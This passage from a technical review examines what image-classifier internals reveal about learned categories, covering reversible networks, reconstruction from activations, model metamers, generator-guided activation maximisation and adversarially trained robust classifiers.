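The fully reversible version had an error rate of 26.7% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet50 with a similar number of weights. A much larger version, which pads the input with zeros to make room for more channels, matched the ResNet50. Running the reversible network backwards from its last convolutional layer recovered ImageNet photographs with an error of about three parts in a million. For pure static, which belongs to no category, the error was about five parts in a million.

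The formulas for running an i-RevNet backwards work with any weights. Apart from rounding errors, the network therefore reconstructs photographs perfectly both before training, when its answers are no better than guesses, and after training, when about 73% of them are correct. So the quality of the reconstruction can't show what the network has learned.

### Inverting a network that has learned nothing

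The i-RevNet is a special design, but ordinary networks with random weights can also be easy to invert. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) replaced the weights of VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, with random numbers, then searched for images whose activations matched those of an original image. The search started from static and used no image prior. Every convolutional layer gave a nearly photographic reconstruction, and the first two fully connected layers gave rough contours. With trained weights, the same search rarely recovered even the contours from the last pooling layer.

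For each layer of their main network, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, so the network wasn't purely random. However, purely random weights also gave closer reconstructions than trained weights on the one image for which they report this comparison.

These results show that a clear reconstruction doesn't have to depend on training, so an untrained copy of a network is a useful control. They don't prove that training destroys detail, because a search may get stuck more often in a trained network. On AlexNet, for example, a search missed colours that decoders recovered.

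The amount of information a network keeps also does not rise or fall consistently with its accuracy. Nash and colleagues trained one digit classifier normally and deliberately overfitted another by training it on only 100 examples. They estimated that the overfitted network kept considerably more information about its input. But in their experiment with shifted and rotated digits, a network without convolutions kept about 11 nats less than a convolutional one and was about 4 percentage points less accurate.

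### Later layers make the category easier to read

If an i-RevNet's layers discard nothing, it may seem odd that they help at all. They can't do it by adding information about the category. For a label $y$, a photograph $x$ and the representations $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ at successive layers,

$$I(y;x)\ge I(y;h_1)\ge I(y;h_2)\ge\cdots$$

Here $I(y;h)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds because each layer computes its output only from the layer before it. The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the category as any later layer.

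A layer can make that information easier to use. In the earlier example, two numbers, each +1 or −1, always match in category A and never match in category B. A classifier that compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right. If a layer first multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for every A and −1 for every B, so a threshold at zero is always right. The layer adds no information about the category, and it discards one of the two original bits.

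Jacobsen and colleagues measured this effect in the i-RevNet on 100 of ImageNet's categories. At each depth, they averaged each channel over all positions and trained a linear classifier on these averages. Its accuracy rose with depth, most steeply over the last three layers, much as it did for an ordinary ResNet. At the last layer, they could keep only the 200 or so directions of greatest variation without significantly reducing accuracy. A linear classifier therefore needs only a small part of the representation, while exact reconstruction needs all of it.

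The network separates categories using its weights, which are the same for every photograph. A reconstruction shows how much of one photograph remains after the network processes it with those weights.

### What the decoder adds

A decoder has weights of its own, and they contain knowledge too. Suppose it has learned perfectly which natural images fit a representation $h$. The probability that it should give to an image $x$ is then

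$$p(x|h)=\begin{cases}p(x)/p(h) & \text{if } x \text{ produces } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p(h)$ is the total probability of all the images that produce $h$. The representation determines which images are eligible, and the decoder's knowledge of photographs determines how likely each of them is.

Green grass in a reconstruction doesn't prove that a layer kept colour. If the layer had lost colour, green and purple versions of a lawn would fit its output equally well, but a decoder trained on photographs would still almost always return the green one.

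One way to separate the two contributions is to compare the decoder with another that is not given the representation. The difference $\log p(x|h)-\log p(x)$ is what the representation added for that image. If 99% of lawns are green and 1% purple, and we consider only colour, then for a layer that keeps colour perfectly the difference is $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats, for a green lawn and $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6 nats, for a purple one. A purple lawn or a blue apple is therefore a much better test of whether a layer keeps colour than a green lawn, which is almost useless for this. Nash and colleagues describe this comparison but report only the term that depends on the representation, which is enough to rank layers.

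Another check is to draw several pictures from the same representation, as Nash and colleagues did with the shifted digits. When Teterwak and colleagues did this, their pictures often flipped from left to right but never seemed to turn upside down. This is hard to interpret because the logits may distinguish upside-down dogs from upright ones, or the generator may never have learned to draw upside-down dogs. Features that vary between samples are therefore better evidence about the representation than features that stay the same. A generator's pictures may also vary less than they should. Nash and colleagues point to an earlier decoder of this type whose designers had to reward variety explicitly to stop it from returning the same picture every time.

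Testing with images that the decoder couldn't have guessed also helps. Teterwak and colleagues gave their ImageNet classifiers and decoders handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs from another collection. The robust network's reconstructions were much better than the ordinary network's, and what the decoder learned from ImageNet can't easily explain a correctly reconstructed digit. When the researchers rotated photographs by 90 degrees, the reconstructed animals were badly distorted, although textures such as undergrowth were reconstructed fairly well. ImageNet's animals are nearly always upright, so either the classifier or the decoder had come to depend on that orientation. A stricter test would train a decoder on photographs without any dogs and then use it to reconstruct a dog.

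### Images that only the network confuses

The opposite problem arises when a network represents two images identically although people can easily tell them apart. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced such images with a new version of the i-RevNet that keeps all the information about its input, even in its final output. Its 1,000 logits are 1,000 of the numbers in that output, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19.

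Because this network can be inverted exactly, the researchers could combine the logits from one photograph, such as a fish, with all the other numbers from another, such as a car, and compute the image that produces both. The result looks like the car, apart from occasional coloured artefacts, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities as the fish for all 1,000 categories. A search using an ordinary ResNet-152 produced similar hybrids whose logits matched approximately.

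Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that the logits contain only a small fraction of the information that people use to tell the categories apart, which is right about images in general but too strong for ordinary photographs. Teterwak and colleagues could decode recognisable pictures from logits because their decoder only had to choose among images that resemble photographs, and few of those fit a given set of 1,000 logits. Far more images fit if any arrangement of pixels is allowed. The hybrid and the photograph of the car have quite different logits, so the network must respond strongly to small differences between them, even though the large visible difference between the hybrid and the fish doesn't change the logits.

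The same researchers found information that was present but unused in their reversible network, which they had trained on handwritten digits. They trained a second classifier on only the numbers that the network ignored when classifying. It got 0.34% of test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the logits. That is a difference of about five digits out of 10,000, so the ignored numbers identified the digits about as well as the logits did.

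Standard training gives the network no reason to use them. If $z_s$ stands for the logits and $z_n$ for the ignored numbers, then

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n|z_s)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers add once the logits are known. If the logits already identify the label, the term is zero, even if the digit can be read clearly from the ignored numbers. Cross-entropy loss rewards only an increase in $I(y;z_s)$.

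Jacobsen and colleagues tested what happens when a network loses the evidence it relies on. They added a single pixel to each training image, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. Their reversible network made no errors on the training images. Without the pixel, it got 57.1% of the test digits wrong, although the whole digit could still be recovered exactly from every layer. An ordinary ResNet got 73.8% wrong. When a textured background indicated the digit instead, the error rates were 73.7% for the reversible network and 87.8% for the ResNet, compared with 90% for guessing.

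Jacobsen and colleagues then trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make those predictions less accurate. This reduced the reversible network's error rate to 34.7% without the pixel and 60.0% with mismatched backgrounds. On ordinary digits, the second classifier's error rate rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. They take this to mean that the ignored numbers now contain little information about the digit, but the numbers must still contain a good deal, because the second classifier was right 72% of the time with ten possible answers.

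### Model metamers

The hybrids take all their visible content from a chosen photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from static instead in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, to avoid biasing the result towards any particular object. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

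Feather and colleagues made metamers for several stages of ten networks, without an image prior. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and if its activations matched the photograph's far better, on three measures, than the activations of two unrelated images match each other. People then saw each image followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. Twenty-two people judged the images from five standard networks, and 21 judged those from five networks trained on larger datasets.

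People could recognise the metamers from early stages, but recognition declined at later stages and approached chance, about 6%, at the last ones. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The network's responses to a metamer and to the original image were generally very close at the chosen stage, so a failed search doesn't explain the result.

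Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on repainted photographs, the method that had made ResNet50 classify images by shape in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. A total variation penalty made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues argue that such priors defeat the purpose of the test, because they hide how far an image the network accepts can be from anything people would recognise.

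Other networks usually couldn't recognise late-stage metamers made for a standard ResNet50 either. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, people and other networks generally recognised the same metamers best. Much of what a late layer discards is therefore specific to that network, and the categories don't require discarding it. This is consistent with the earlier algebra, in which the labels leave a great deal undetermined, so it can differ between networks.

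People may have peculiar blind spots too, but this method can't find them because it requires access to every activation. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and design made metamers much more recognisable, so a recognition system needn't have so many blind spots. *MAME*, another project, uses feedback from people's perception to guide its search for metamers.

Training on deliberately altered images was one of the changes that helped, although late-stage metamers still weren't fully recognisable. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that this kind of training also made classifiers more likely to keep their answer when a small change turned the image into a member of another category. A classifier that learns to ignore all small changes will ignore some that change the category. The results are compatible,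 because Jacobsen searched for the most damaging changes within a fixed limit, whereas Feather and colleagues took whatever image their search reached from static.

### What a lost difference establishes

Metamers, which are different images that produce exactly the same activations at a layer, support a firmer conclusion than successful reconstructions do. Any computation that uses only those activations gives the same result for all of the images. Inversion can therefore show which differences between images a layer has discarded, and the network can't recover those differences from that layer to use in its answer.

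The argument can fail in the many networks with connections that skip layers, because a difference lost along one route could survive along another. Feather and colleagues avoided this problem by using only stages where all the routes rejoin.

The match also has to be close enough, and the i-RevNet shows why this is difficult. The network discards nothing, but about 1,000 directions of change in a photograph, out of roughly 150,000, accounted for 80% of its last convolutional layer's measured response to small changes. Changes in most other directions barely affect the representation, so two visibly different images could match almost perfectly. When a match is approximate, it is therefore safer to say that a layer responds very weakly to a difference than that the layer has lost it.

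Recognisable metamers are much weaker evidence than unrecognisable ones. As Feather and colleagues point out, a model that copied its input would pass their test. The reversible i-RevNet would also pass at every convolutional layer, even before training, because no other image produces exactly the same activations there as the original photograph.

An unrecognisable metamer doesn't show that a network lacks a particular fact about a category, either. If a noisy pattern produces the same activations in a late layer as a photograph of an elephant, the layers after it can't distinguish the two. But the pattern differs from an elephant in many ways at once, so the match doesn't show whether the layer has lost the number of legs, their position or something else. To show that a layer ignores the number of heads on an ostrich, we would need two natural-looking images that differ only in whether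 the ostrich has one head or two, and the layer would have to represent them almost identically. Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions with the wrong number of hockey players come close to this, but about half of their reconstructions received a different label from the original, so the logits may well reflect the change.

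## If an added image prior makes the pictures realistic, whose knowledge do they show?

Activation maximisation produces its most realistic pictures when the search combines a classifier with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. A dumbbell in such a picture may have one handle and two matching ends. The classifier may have scored that arrangement higher than others, or the second network may rarely produce any other.

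### Dividing the credit

Bayes' rule separates the two contributions:

$$\log p(x|y)=\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)-\log p(y)$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image of a dumbbell is most probable. The classifier supplies the first term but doesn't determine the second, $p(x)$, so that has to come from something else.

Comparing two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows which term mattered:

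$$\log\frac{p(x_1|y)}{p(x_2|y)}=\log\frac{p(y|x_1)}{p(y|x_2)}+\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "dumbbell" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a dumbbell, 0.99 for a grid of loose dumbbell ends, and 0.00001 for a photograph of a banana. Suppose also that the prior gives the two photographs equal probability, a million times that of the grid. We can compare the images by adding the natural logs of the two probabilities. The dumbbell photograph scores about 11.5 higher than the banana on the classifier's term and the same on the prior's, so the choice of object comes entirely from the classifier. The dumbbell photograph scores about 0.04 lower than the grid on the classifier's term but 13.8 higher on the prior's, so the handle comes from the prior.

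A perfect $p(x)$ would contain a lot of information about dumbbells, including that they have a weight at each end, because it covers photographs of them. It would lack only their name, so even a BagNet, which ignores layout, could steer it towards whole dumbbells.

### Searching a generator's codes

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator as the prior. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its training rewarded images whose pixels and features were close to the original's and which a discriminator could not tell from photographs.

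The search changes the generator's input, a code of 4,096 numbers, instead of changing pixels. At each step the generator turns the code into an image and the classifier scores the image. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through both networks to the code, while their weights stay fixed. For category $c$, the search maximises

$$z_c(G(h))-\lambda\|h\|$$

where $h$ is the code and $G$ is the generator. The researchers also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

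Many of the results looked almost real, such as a single table lamp in the middle of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that CaffeNet captures much global structure, even in its output layer. But their comparison of generators complicates this conclusion, because the same classifier typically produced highly repeated fragments when they used a generator whose codes came from a convolutional layer.

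They suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area of the image, so the search has to settle separately in each area whether the image will contain one robin or four. A sixth-layer code can set the number and position of the robins at once. The classifier may have scored a single robin higher in both cases, but its gradient produced a coherent layout only with the generator that used sixth-layer codes.

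The generator also worked better with some classifiers than others. Pictures from GoogLeNet were worse than those from CaffeNet, and pictures from ResNet50 were worse still, although both networks classify more accurately than CaffeNet. The researchers mainly attribute this to the generator having learned from CaffeNet's features, which made it work less well for networks with a different design. They add that gradients may also pass less easily through deeper networks. Under either explanation, a poor picture from ResNet50 doesn't show that the network has learned less about the category.

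### Keeping the generator and changing the classifier

To find out how much the generator contributed, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers and used the same generator with each. Each classifier had 2,000 categories, made up of the usual 1,000 and a second version of each with altered photographs. They altered the photographs by rearranging their quarters for one classifier, swapping their colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third.

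The altered categories produced cut-up objects, strange colours and washed-out details, while the ordinary ones often produced coherent, sharp pictures with realistic colours. So the generator does not turn everything into a normal photograph, and a classifier can control both layout and colour through it.

The experiment is less informative about ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The first of the new classifiers had to distinguish a bird from the same bird with its quarters rearranged, so its labels forced it to learn layout. ImageNet contains no such pairs. The method can evidently display knowledge of layout when a classifier has it, but the classifiers in this test were trained in a way that specially encouraged it. A better test would use the same generator to produce images of a BagNet's categories. If the BagNet's birds came out whole, then whole birds from CaffeNet would not be evidence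 that CaffeNet knows how a bird's parts fit together.

For some ordinary categories, the images showed only parts of the object. Dogs often appeared as patches of fur instead of a four-legged animal. The researchers found that only 4% of the Irish terrier photographs in the training set showed the dog in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. They moved the standard views from five such categories into five new categories and trained a classifier on all 1,005 categories. The images for the new categories showed a terrier standing on its feet and a whole school bus with wheels and windows.

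Here too, learning the pose would have helped the classifier predict the new labels. But the patches of fur show that the generator did not turn every texture into a whole animal, so when a whole animal does appear, the classifier's score probably contributed to it.

A network trained on a tenth of the photographs labelled only 20.2% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for one trained on all of them. Its pictures were worse but still usually identifiable. This result is hard to interpret, because a network can learn roughly what a category looks like and still confuse it with similar ones, but a good generator could also supply much of the detail that the network hasn't learned.

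*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) reports a smaller experiment with StyleGAN2, a generator that draws human faces. The researchers altered the weights of a single unit in a classifier's last convolutional layers and visualised the unit again after each change. Most changes had little effect on the picture, but some altered it considerably. After enough damage, the search could not move away from the code the prior favoured. The generator would presumably still draw a believable face from that code, so a believable face alone is no evidence about the unit.

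### Plug and Play Generative Networks, term by term

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned the decomposition into a general recipe. At each step, the program adds this change to the image:

$$\Delta x=\epsilon_1\nabla_x\log p(x)+\epsilon_2\nabla_x\log p(y|x)+\epsilon_3 n$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $n$ is random noise with a spread of 1.

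The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards photographs in general, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to the chosen category. The noise lets the process visit many images instead of settling on one.

A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise, provides an estimate of the $\epsilon_1$ term. If $R(x)$ is the cleaned version of an image and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise used in training, then

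$$\nabla_x\log p(x)\approx\frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

A clean photograph is more probable than a noisy one, so the change that the network makes points towards more probable images.

With only the $\epsilon_2$ term, the recipe produces unrecognisable images with high scores, like those from 2014. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on pixel values amounts to a very crude $\epsilon_1$ term. A denoiser trained on real photographs modelled them poorly, and the images made with it grew blurry and changed only slightly in hundreds of steps.

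Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied the recipe to a generator's codes, with $p(h)$ in place of $p(x)$. In their best version, the generator makes an image from a code and AlexNet converts the image back into a code. The difference between the two codes supplies the $\epsilon_1$ term.

They then varied the strength of the learned prior while drawing planetariums. Without the prior, the process kept returning nearly the same planetarium. A small amount let it move from one planetarium to another, while a large amount overrode the classifier and produced generic images. The noise term contributed little. The best pictures came with $\epsilon_3=10^{-17}$, which is practically no noise, and larger amounts often made them worse. The learned prior was therefore the main source of variety, although the noise term was meant to provide it.

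Setting $\epsilon_1$ to zero does not remove the whole prior, because the generator still turns every code into an image. To test the generator's contribution separately, the researchers trained one without a discriminator, and its images were blurrier. They compared the generators by reconstructing real photographs without using a category's score, so the sharpness can't have come from that score.

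An Inception network gave the intended label to 59.6% of the finished pictures, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. The pictures were also less varied than real photographs of the same category. The generated pictures aren't exact samples from $p(x|y)$, since the researchers chose the sizes of the three terms partly by how good the results looked.

### Categories the generator never saw

Another way to separate the classifier's knowledge from the generator's is to request a category the generator wasn't trained on. Nguyen and colleagues combined their ImageNet generator with a classifier of 205 kinds of scene and got realistic alleys and hotel rooms, although the generator hadn't trained on those categories. But ImageNet photographs contain plenty of walls, beds and windows, so the generator may have learned the contents of a hotel room without the label.

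They also replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, and searched for images that fitted a given caption. This process could distinguish a red car from a blue one, but it failed on "giraffe" and "people", which were not among the generator's categories. The failure on "giraffe" is what one would expect if the generator supplied the shapes of animals.

The researchers offer other possible explanations. Gradients from different words in a caption can conflict, the captioning network is easy to fool, and gradients may weaken as they pass through such a deep combination of networks. "Woman" and "tarmac" came out reasonably well, although neither is an ImageNet category. A cleaner experiment would take a classifier that recognises giraffes and test it with two generators, only one of which had trained on photographs containing giraffes.

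### A classifier with an autoencoder in front

Other researchers argue that ordinary classifiers already contain most of what is needed to generate images. Wang and Torr (2022), in *Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators*, claim to prove that classifiers "have learned the data distribution" and can compete with dedicated image generators. Their pictures are detailed and varied, but producing them took a good deal of help from outside the classifier.

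The most important addition is a masked autoencoder, which hides random patches of an image and fills them in from the rest. Wang and Torr place it in front of the classifier, so the classifier scores the filled-in image. They start with images of 64 by 64 pixels and increase the size in stages. They also penalise pictures of the same category for resembling each other. Another loss term makes the mean and spread of the pictures' features match those of real photographs from the category, much as VITAL does. By default, they optimise for two classifiers at once.

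When they removed the autoencoder, the pictures were no longer meaningful to people. Blurring the gradients instead gave much worse results than the autoencoder. This dependence on the autoencoder is a problem for their claim, because an autoencoder that can fill in the hidden half of a fish has learned how the parts of a fish fit together, and it learned this from photographs, independently of the classifier.

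The numerical results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Inception score is high when the Inception network classifies each picture with high confidence and the pictures cover many categories. Wang and Torr report a score of 326, while Nguyen and colleagues had measured 210 for real photographs of the same size. The higher score can't mean that the generated pictures are more realistic than real photographs. One of the two classifiers was itself an Inception network, so the search was directly increasing a quantity close to the score.

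Their FID was 6.88, slightly better than the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the time. However, they mark only their own figure as a "differentiable" version of FID, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. FID also compares feature statistics, which is close to what one of their added terms optimises.

Many of the pictures of tench showed the fish alone, although anglers often hold it in the training photographs. This does seem to reveal something about the classifiers, which can evidently score a tench highly without the fingers that BagNet relied on. The added terms may also be part of the reason the fish appeared alone.

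### Reading the training images from the weights

In *Generator Born from Classifier*, Yu and Wang (2023) tried to train a generator without any photographs. Their method uses a classifier's weights as well as its answers. The earlier argument that a classifier doesn't determine $p(x)$ was about its answers. The weights also depend on the photographs used to train the classifier, so they may contain more information about $p(x)$ than the answers do.

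The method relies on a mathematical result about some kinds of network. If gradient descent continues long enough after the network has learned to label all its training images correctly, the weights approach a solution that, apart from some rescaling, satisfies

$$\theta=\sum_i\sum_{c\ne y_i}\mu_{ic}\left(\nabla_\theta z_{y_i}(x_i)-\nabla_\theta z_c(x_i)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ is a number that is zero except for the images nearest the boundary between categories. In a linear classifier with two categories, A and B, the weights are therefore a weighted sum of the A training images nearest the boundary, minus the same kind of sum for B.

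Yu and Wang train a generator to produce images that satisfy this condition, so that training on those images could have led to the classifier's weights. The only image prior is a total variation penalty. They tested the method on small classifiers with three fully connected layers. One had trained on 500 handwritten digits, and others had each trained on 100 face photographs of 32 by 32 pixels to recognise an attribute such as sex. The generators produced recognisable digits and faces.

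In this case the information about digits and faces did come from the classifier, but it may be about particular training images instead of the category. In Yu and Wang's simple example with points on a plane, the classifiers assign labels to large regions, while the generators' samples cluster around the few training points. With 50 photographs per category, a generator could do well by recovering some of them.

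The theory also assumes that the classifier has labelled every training image correctly. In the 2016 experiments, CaffeNet was trained on all the ImageNet photographs but labelled only 79.5% of them correctly. So there is no strong reason to expect the method to recover a dumbbell from an ImageNet classifier like CaffeNet.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, make a similar claim with no generator and no autoencoder. They build an image from layers $P_r$ of different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, enlarge them all to full size, and add them together:

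$$I=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\left(\sum_r\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the pixel values within the normal range. The program optimises all the layers at once so that CLIP scores the image as a match for a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

A row of four pixels shows why the layers help. Suppose the coarsest layer is a single number that controls all four pixels, the middle layer has two numbers that control two pixels each, and the finest has one number per pixel. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, one step changes each pixel by 4 units through the coarsest layer, 2 through the middle layer and 1 through the finest, or 7 in total. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, it cancels in the two coarser layers and each pixel changes by only 1 unit, so broad shapes grow seven times as fast as speckle.

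The finest layer alone can represent any image, so the layers don't rule out any images. They change which images the search reaches first, as rescaling waves in frequency space does. The search also stops after only 100 steps.

At each step, the program averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and noise, and over three versions of CLIP. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got the usual meaningless patterns. Adding the random changes and the extra models produced some structure, and adding the layers produced a coherent picture. They show this for one example. Most of their other evidence is also a selection of pictures, without measurements of how often the method succeeds.

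They do measure the mixture of broad and fine waves in a picture, and find that it matches the mixture in natural photographs. But the layers tend to produce broad waves whatever the text is, so the match is mainly evidence about the layers rather than CLIP.

The sum of layers contains no information about volcanoes, however, so the content of a recognisable eruption must have come from CLIP. Direct Ascent Synthesis is therefore better evidence than Wang and Torr's pictures that a network can hold the information needed to draw without having been trained to draw.

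The result with CLIP is still not evidence about ordinary classifiers. CLIP learned to match images with captions, which, unlike a label such as "dumbbell", can mention how many objects there are and how they are arranged. SigLIP, a related model, did far better than a network trained on labels in Doshi and colleagues' test with rearranged tiles. Fort and Whitaker write that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models", but they found that some versions of CLIP worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason.

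The text prompts also guided the pictures, and the researchers sometimes had to use them to ask for a single, whole object. For many pictures, they steered the search away from "multiple exposure" to stop images from stacking on top of each other, and for flags they added "cohesive single subject". They also discouraged written text, because CLIP otherwise tended to spell out the request.

### Diffusion models and internal features

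Zhou and colleagues' 2026 method, EnergyDPS, explicitly separates the image prior's contribution from the feature's. Its target, $p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}$, has the same form as the decomposition, with the activation of an internal feature, $s(x)$, in place of the classifier's log-probability. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it gradually. At every step, the model predicts the finished image, and the program computes how to change the current noisy image to raise the feature's activation in that prediction. The program then changes the noisy image slightly in that direction.

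Zhou and colleagues compared methods of generating pictures that activate a model's features, including MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through its text input. They used 100 features of DINOv3, which is not a classifier, and adjusted each method so that its pictures activated the features about equally. Four people and two AI models saw four pictures per feature, without knowing which method had made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a meaning.

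| Method | Activation | People's rating | GPT-5.4's rating | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS produced much clearer pictures than MACO, but the features responded just as strongly to MACO's odd-looking images. The natural appearance of the EnergyDPS pictures therefore came from the diffusion model.

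In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while using CLIP to pull the picture towards a fixed text prompt with increasing strength. The picture's content changed greatly, which shows that very different pictures can activate a feature to a similar degree. They present this as a warning against guiding such pictures with text, but a diffusion model's biases could also add content that the feature doesn't determine, and do so less noticeably. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the network. Repeating the search with diffusion models trained on different collections of photographs would help identify these additions, because anything that changed with the diffusion model would be unlikely to come from the feature.

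## Do classifiers trained differently produce whole objects?

Without an image prior, activation maximisation on an ordinary classifier tends to produce static or scattered fragments. Adding a generator can make the image more coherent, but some of that coherence then comes from the generator. Researchers have therefore also tried training the classifier differently. If the same kind of network can produce whole objects after different training, the usual training causes the fragments, not classification itself.

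### Training on the worst nearby image

A change too slight for people to notice can make an ordinary classifier give almost any answer. Adversarial training is the standard defence. It lowers the loss on the worst image within a small distance of each photograph, instead of on the photograph itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

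$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. For each photograph, the program first moves the pixels a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back whenever the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this second step by showing that, if only one change produces the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at that change.

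The ImageNet classifiers discussed below were trained with seven steps and a limit of 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 3 spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values in a photograph alters each one by about 0.008, or two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Suppose, for example, that every photograph in one category contains two cues. One is a faint speckle that shifts each pixel value up or down by 0.004. The other is a patch of 100 by 100 pixels that is darker by about 0.3, though this varies with the lighting. Ordinary training may rely mainly on the speckle because it never varies. But adding or removing the speckle takes a change of length only 1.6, while removing the patch takes a change of about 52. If changes are limited to a length of 3, an attack can give every photograph the wrong speckle but can undo only about 6% of the patch's darkening.

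If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w\cdot x$, the worst change lowers it by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Weights of length 1 separate the categories by 1.6 points when placed on the speckle and by 52 points when placed on the patch, and in both cases the attack can lower the score by up to 3 points. Adversarial training therefore moves weight from the speckle to the patch. The gradient of this score with respect to the pixels is $w$, so after this training a search that follows the gradient produces patches instead of speckle. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but roughly the same argument applies near each photograph.

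The argument applies only to cues that a small change can erase. The end of a dumbbell is large and clear, so the toy dumbbell classifier could survive adversarial training, and reversing it would still fill the frame with detached dumbbell ends. Adversarial training also still leaves the quantity $c(x)$ free, because its loss depends only on the label probabilities.

*MAGIC* (2022) describes two explanations that other researchers have given for the object-like gradients of robust classifiers. One is that these classifiers learn more high-level features. The other is that adversarial training keeps the gradients close to the set of realistic images, which concerns how the search changes an image rather than what the network has learned. Both could be true, but Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions from robust logits suggest that the second isn't the whole explanation.

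### Inverting a robust representation

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained two ResNet50s on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and insect. The networks had the same design and were trained on the same photographs with the same schedule, and only the loss differed.

The researchers then chose a source image and a target photograph, and changed the source over 10,000 steps, without an image prior, to make its representation in the layer before the logits match the target's. With the ordinary network, the representations matched closely, but the image often still looked like the source. Jacobsen and colleagues exploited the same weakness in their hybrids of a fish and a car. With the robust network, the image came to resemble the target in its main features, though not exactly, whether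 the search started from another photograph or from random noise.

A further test limited how far the image could move from the source. The ordinary network's representation of the image approached that of the target after a small change. The robust network's representation approached the target's only after changes much larger than those used in its training, so adversarial training had affected far more than the network's response to images that differed slightly from each photograph.

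The robust network also gave recognisable reconstructions of photographs from outside its nine categories, and of patterned images that belonged to no category. As with the blue apple, these are evidence about single images, not categories. The evidence for the resemblance consists of example pictures, although Feather and colleagues' tests of metamers with people also support it.

### Drawing categories with one robust classifier

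Many of the same researchers then used robust ResNet50s to draw categories. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, searched for an image $x$ that minimises the ordinary loss for a chosen label $y$:

$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|\le 40}L(x',y)$$

This amounts to maximising the probability after softmax with no image prior, the same objective Chollet used when he produced an unrecognisable magpie. The search takes 60 steps and must stay within a distance of 40 of its starting image, $x_0$.

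The starting image is based on statistics of a category's photographs, not random static. The researchers shrank the photographs to 56 by 56 pixels and measured the average picture and how the pixel values vary together. They then drew a random picture from a normal distribution with the same average and variation, and enlarged it. Because a category has only about 1,300 photographs and each small picture has 9,408 numbers, the random picture is in effect the average photograph plus a random mixture of the ways the real ones differ from it.

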